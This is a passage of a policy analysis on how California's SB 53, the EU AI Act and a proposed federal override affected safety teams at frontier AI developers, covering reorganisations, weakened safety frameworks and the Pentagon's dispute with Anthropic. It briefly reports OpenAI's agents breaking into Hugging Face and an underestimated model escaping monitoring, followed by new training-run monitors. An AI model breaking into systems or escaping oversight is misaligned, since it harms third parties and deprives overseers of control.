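Suppose the invented company could spend $10 million preparing for Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, and expects this to save it $15 million in penalties, disputes and rushed work. The preparation is worth starting if the law is certain to survive. If managers see a 50% chance that Congress will cancel the law first, the expected saving falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the cost, and they will want to wait. The possibility of cancellation therefore weakens the law's effect in 2026, even if Congress never acts.

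A federal override may also prevent states from penalizing past violations. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from enforcing the affected laws as well as from adopting new ones. A company that broke SB 53 in 2026 could have hoped that California would lose its power to sue before the case was ready.

Companies have to comply with state AI laws as they stand, even while Congress considers overriding them. A developer that ignored SB 53 because of a bill in Congress would still owe the penalty if the bill failed, and every attempt to override state AI laws so far has failed. OpenAI designed a governance framework to meet all three state laws while Congress was still debating the issue. Developers also need many of the same documents for the EU's AI Act, so overriding SB 53 would not save them much work.

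Colorado's experience gives companies reasons both to prepare for state AI laws and to wait. The law firm Proskauer sensibly told employers to prepare as though the state's AI Act would take effect on 30 June. But Colorado replaced the law 47 days before that date, and employers who had waited avoided some unnecessary work. Managers who remember this may meet a new law's fairly cheap requirements on time, such as publishing a framework, and postpone the expensive ones, such as hiring a team with enough people and authority to enforce that framework.

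The midterms should reduce this problem, because a Democratic Congress is unlikely to override SB 53 without replacing it with something at least as strong. A head of safety can reasonably tell managers that SB 53's duties will probably last until 2029. That case was weaker in the summer of 2025, when the House had just voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years.

### One federal regulator or several states

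A single federal regulator could be a stronger threat than several states. The FRONTIER Act would set larger fines than SB 53 and add three things SB 53 lacks: outside verification, minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the power to stop a model. A federal agency could also use classified information and hire specialists who would otherwise be spread across state offices. Companies would have one regulator's decisions to study, so a safety team's predictions would apply to the whole country.

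But if there is only one regulator, its failure affects the whole country. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would appoint the under secretary and decide on emergency orders. An administration that wanted fast releases could leave the under secretary's post empty, license undemanding verification organisations or never issue an emergency order. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and spending, but not lower them. The FTC cancelled a 20-year order against Rytr after about a year, when it lost interest in the case. By contrast, California could still sue OpenAI in November 2026 whatever the White House thought of the case.

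Floor preemption would largely avoid this choice. Developers would face a federal regulator with stronger sanctions, and states could go further if that regulator became passive. Companies would complain, with some justification, that they still had to follow several sets of rules. That duplication would help a safety team, because managers could not escape every regulator by winning over one administration.

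### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the federal government used its power as a customer to press Anthropic, a frontier developer, to loosen its safety limits. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

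Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The government normally reserves this designation for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and it restricts military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

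Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It said the Pentagon had accepted similar principles on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Critics doubted that OpenAI's contract was as strict as Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts that spring but free to work with other agencies.

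This threat was stronger than almost any that developers have faced over safety. The government acted on the day it said it would, and the possible loss was many times the largest fine SB 53 allows. A safety team that wants to restrict how customers use a model now has to expect managers to ask how the federal government might retaliate. Refusing also had some commercial benefit, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, but few managers would count on that happening.

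Less than four months later, the same administration forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because it considered their safeguards too weak. The FRONTIER Act would have set written rules for this kind of action. It would not have covered the Pentagon's earlier punishment of Anthropic, which was over limits on use rather than a belief that Claude posed a catastrophic risk.

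## What happened to safety teams inside the companies

If a law had strengthened a safety team, the team would have more money and staff, report to someone senior who doesn't also run research or sales, or win more arguments about release dates. The timing of these changes would also have to fit the timing of the law. The EU's duties for frontier developers began on 2 August 2025, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the AI Office could punish developers from 2 August 2026.

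Timing alone proves little because these companies were growing so fast. If a developer doubled its safety staff in 2026 and also doubled the rest of its workforce, the safety team would be larger but might have no more influence. Better evidence would be a safety budget that grew faster than the research budget, or a launch that managers postponed to meet a new legal duty. Developers publish almost no evidence of this kind. The public record consists mostly of reorganisations, departures and revised safety frameworks. It contains no clear case of legal pressure giving safety staff more authority, apart from the terms two attorneys general obtained for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

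### Teams created, merged and dissolved

| Date | Company or law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Creates the Superalignment team |
| November 2023 | Meta | Breaks up its Responsible AI team and moves most members to generative AI |
| February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Forms an AI safety and alignment organisation |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Disbands the Superalignment team after both its leaders resign |
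| September 2024 | OpenAI | Creates the Mission Alignment team |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolves the AGI Readiness team |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties begin |
| August 2025 | xAI | Co-founder Igor Babuschkin leaves to start a firm that will fund AI safety research |
| January 2026 | SB 53 | Takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbands the Mission Alignment team |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Lead safeguards researcher leaves |
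| July 2026 | OpenAI | Head of safety systems leaves, and safety teams move under a research executive |
| August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission can impose fines |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | A researcher resigns publicly over safety |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Dismisses three safety researchers |

OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote on resigning that safety had lost out to products, according to techyes' *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were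 still at OpenAI. This is one of the few public headcounts, and it comes from a critic. Other departing staff often blamed changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

All of that happened while developers' promises were still voluntary, but OpenAI kept dissolving and merging teams after the laws took effect. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Gizmodo reported that Achiam resigned in July, a few days before news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving.

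When Heidecke left, OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made safety staff report to a research leader. The news broke on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so the change wasn't a response to the attack.

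The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, favours having a senior executive outside research and product development monitor risk. OpenAI may have another executive who fits that description, and a company can show compliance in other ways, so the reorganisation wasn't necessarily a breach. But OpenAI reorganised three weeks before the AI Office gained the power to issue fines. If OpenAI had feared the AI Office, it would more likely have given its safety staff a separate reporting line to its leadership.

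A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether OpenAI still has a team that can assess a model's risks as a whole.

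There is a reasonable case for merging safety with research. Ari Waldman's research on privacy showed how little influence specialists can have on engineers who work apart from them. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can notice a problem months before a separate department would. But an executive responsible for both research progress and safety can settle a disagreement between the two before the chief executive or the board hears about it.

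Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI was replacing commercial executives at the same time, including its head of revenue, so some of these exits may have had little to do with safety. OpenAI gets far more press attention than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so its longer list of reorganisations doesn't prove it treats safety staff worse.

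### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

Changes to safety frameworks are easier to compare because companies publish the frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed comparison so far, collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would trigger it. When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework 75% of the time.

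| Date of revision | Framework | Changed commitments that became weaker | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | 82% | 22 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | 94% | 10 |
| August 2025 | xAI | 63% | 7 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 74% | 8 |
| December 2025 | xAI | 25% | 5 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | 93% | 26 |
| April 2026 | Meta, version 2 | 46% | 57 |
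| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 38% | 11 |
| June 2026 | xAI | 71% | 10 |

The 75% figure excludes new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, slightly under half of all changes weakened the frameworks. Zhu also counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, and without those mixed cases the 75% figure falls to 70%. Claude models did much of the coding, even though their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Repeat runs by the models mostly agreed on which commitments had become weaker, but agreed less on how well companies had announced the changes.

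SB 53 doesn't seem to have made much difference to this pattern. Of the commitments that companies changed, 78% became weaker in revisions before the law took effect and 72% in revisions afterwards, too small a difference to mean much with so few revisions. Companies that signed the EU's Code also didn't clearly do better than Meta, which refused to sign. Meta added more commitments than any other company, while Anthropic, which signed, loosened nearly everything it changed in version 3.0.

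Anthropic changed the central commitment in its framework. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced what remained of that pledge with one that applies only under certain conditions, including clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It said that it wanted commitments it could still achieve while others raced ahead. That summer it still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, so a weaker written pledge doesn't always lead to less cautious behaviour.

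Other frameworks let companies take rivals into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets managers consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

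The product manager in the earlier example, worried about a rival's launch, could now cite the company's own framework to argue against the month's delay. If several companies have such a clause, one careless release could let all of them lower their standards, each citing another as justification.

Companies also change their frameworks without clearly telling readers. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted 30% of the material changes and described another 34% only vaguely. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Safety researchers who want to hold managers to a promise must first notice that it has been removed.

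### Separate documents for the law

The clearest direct effect of the laws is that companies have written new documents to satisfy them. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. In it, Anthropic promises, in almost the same words as the law, to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices match "emerging legal requirements". The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the EU requires. It is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the older Preparedness Framework still governs OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, including internal practices that go further than the law.

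This split limits how much SB 53 can help a safety team, because the law holds a company only to the framework it publishes under that law. If the company makes a stricter promise only in its voluntary document, breaking that promise probably falls outside SB 53, although a state could still call it deceptive.

Anthropic moved a promise about security testing from its voluntary document to its legal one. Until 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company would develop plans for security audits, and that it expected these to include testing by renowned outside experts. The Compliance Framework says that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new promise is vaguer, but managers can't ignore it without risking a penalty. A safety team could use it to stop the company from cancelling tests altogether, though it would be of little help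 in an argument over whether the tests were thorough enough.

Legal language has sometimes replaced stricter terms. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. That was a low bar, but outsiders could check it. xAI replaced it with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase that echoes the EU's Code. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". The Code requires a review at least once a year, so Microsoft replaced a better practice with the legal minimum.

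Anthropic's account suggests that SB 53 initially required little new safety work. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It later described much of its Compliance Framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Anthropic has an interest in appearing ahead of the law, but the history supports its account. Anthropic also pointed out that voluntary frameworks like its own had helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. A law modelled on what leading companies already do will mostly affect companies that do less or later want to stop.

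### Who does the compliance work

At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a chief privacy officer would be an executive whose main job is managing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks partly on whether they included this role. The median score on that criterion was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three other companies mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies' frameworks gave internal auditors no part.

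Anthropic's post is too old to be a result of either law, since its October 2024 policy already gave a Responsible Scaling Officer a say over safeguards. For most companies, Stelling and colleagues could not tell who would make the final decision to pause development. They scored only what the companies had written down. Neither they nor Zhu measured compliance with the EU's Code or SB 53, so a developer could have created a strong compliance post in 2026 that would not appear in either study.

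The public record doesn't establish whether lawyers or safety researchers lead this work, but Anthropic's revisions to its Compliance Framework suggest that safety researchers still determine at least part of what it says. The company revised the framework's risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026, and said the July revision kept one of them in line with its voluntary policy. Lawyers could have copied the new text into the legal document, but somebody who understood the models had to choose the threshold.

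The best-known launches that companies delayed or withheld in Europe are weak evidence of safety teams' influence, because the disputes mainly concerned privacy law and would have helped privacy lawyers more than safety teams. Google postponed Bard in 2023 because of data protection. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU an upcoming model that could process images. It blamed unpredictable regulation, by which it mainly meant privacy rules on training data.

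Nobody on a safety team appears to have said publicly that SB 53 or the EU's Code helped them win an argument over a release. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years and improved auditing. This is only an opinion about what a stricter law might have done, but it suggests at least one insider thought the existing rules were too weak.

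### Staff who looked for help outside

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they warned the public about AI risks. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Eighteen months later, SB 53 gave some of them part of what they had asked for. Safety staff may have used its protected channels since then without outsiders knowing, because most such reports would be confidential.

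The next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, instead called on the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total reached 1,224 by the following day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

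Some company leaders supported the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, perhaps because they worried about their careers or disliked publicity.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no company could risk slowing down alone. If they are right, a safety team could convince its managers that a model is dangerous and still fail to persuade them to delay it. A rule that makes every company wait could help by reducing what each one loses by delaying, even if fines stay the same.

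A month's delay cost the invented company about $164 million, assuming missed sales never came back. If a regulator made its rivals wait too, and three-quarters of those customers bought the model later, the month would cost about $41 million. An expected fine of $30 million would then justify a delay of about 22 days, up from five and a half. Executives may have supported the letter for this reason, though a company can also endorse a future slowdown while racing until it begins.

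Some staff chose to leave. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard, both at work and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. Mission Local reported that another Anthropic researcher quit publicly in early September over AI's risks.

Resignations are poor evidence about the law because people leave for many reasons. But anyone who resigns gives up whatever influence they had inside the company. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October described former colleagues as afraid to speak up, which is some evidence that SB 53's protections have not made safety staff feel secure.

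### Other reasons for companies to be careful

Companies strengthened some safeguards in 2026, and the most expensive known example followed an accident. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

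If the hypothetical company spends $1 billion a year on the training this rule covers, the monitoring would cost it $200 million a year. That is more than the cost of the one-month delay its safety team couldn't get, and 200 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

OpenAI said it made the changes because of the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its coming Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model that escaped and so had not been monitoring it. Regulators may have added to the pressure, since the AI Office had gained its power to fine 16 days before the announcement and California lawmakers had just held a hearing on the attack. But OpenAI would have had good reason to monitor its models without pressure from either.

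Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first from OpenAI to meet the critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. The voluntary framework seems to have worked as intended here. A safety team could point to a test result and a rule its managers had already accepted.

On 16 November, OpenAI also announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conversations with employees, disputes and publication, which could give a worried researcher another person to talk to. California sued OpenAI the same day. A programme like this takes longer than a day to arrange, but regulatory pressure could still have prompted it, because the state had been investigating for weeks and the White House had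 given developers until the end of December to hire outside auditors. Public embarrassment since July could explain the programme equally well.

A private lawsuit may have led OpenAI to add protections for children. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were also pressing the company on child safety, so the lawsuit's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

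Investors don't want an accident just before a stock market listing, but they also like quick releases and simple organisations. Constantin reported that OpenAI described the disputed change to its Preparedness work as part of streamlining before its listing. Customers also want different things. A bank wants a model that won't break into other companies' systems, while the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how it could use Claude.

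The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from company policies. Insurers that exclude these liabilities have no reason to inspect a company's safety work or to demand improvements in the way that fire insurers demand sprinklers.

Recruitment is probably the most constant of these pressures, because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. The 2026 letter shows that many employees worry about the speed of AI development, so a company that mistreats its safety team risks losing other researchers. OpenAI has nevertheless reorganised its safety staff repeatedly.

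### What stays confidential

Frontier developers don't generally publish how much they spend on safety, how many people work on it or how often managers overrule those people. Much of what they report to California and the AI Office is confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledged that a developer's report can be hard to check without access to its internal models, but said developers had little incentive to mislead. They may have little incentive to lie outright, but a company can describe its tests accurately and leave out that the safety team wanted more of them.

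Outside evaluators have gained slightly more access to the companies' models. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first assessment to compare the risks from such models across companies. This kind of assessment can show what a model might do, but it provides little information about who decides whether to release it.

The secrecy also hides safety teams' successes. If a team persuades managers to fix a model before launch, customers see only a better product. Without Musk's lawsuit, the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested might have stayed secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new laws have helped safety teams in dozens of similar arguments or prevented companies from weakening their frameworks further.

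The public record can therefore rule out only large effects of the laws. They didn't stop OpenAI from placing safety under a research executive, or Anthropic from giving up its pledge to pause. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish a yearly count of safety staff. Published next to the number of researchers, that count would at least show whether safety teams were growing faster than their companies.
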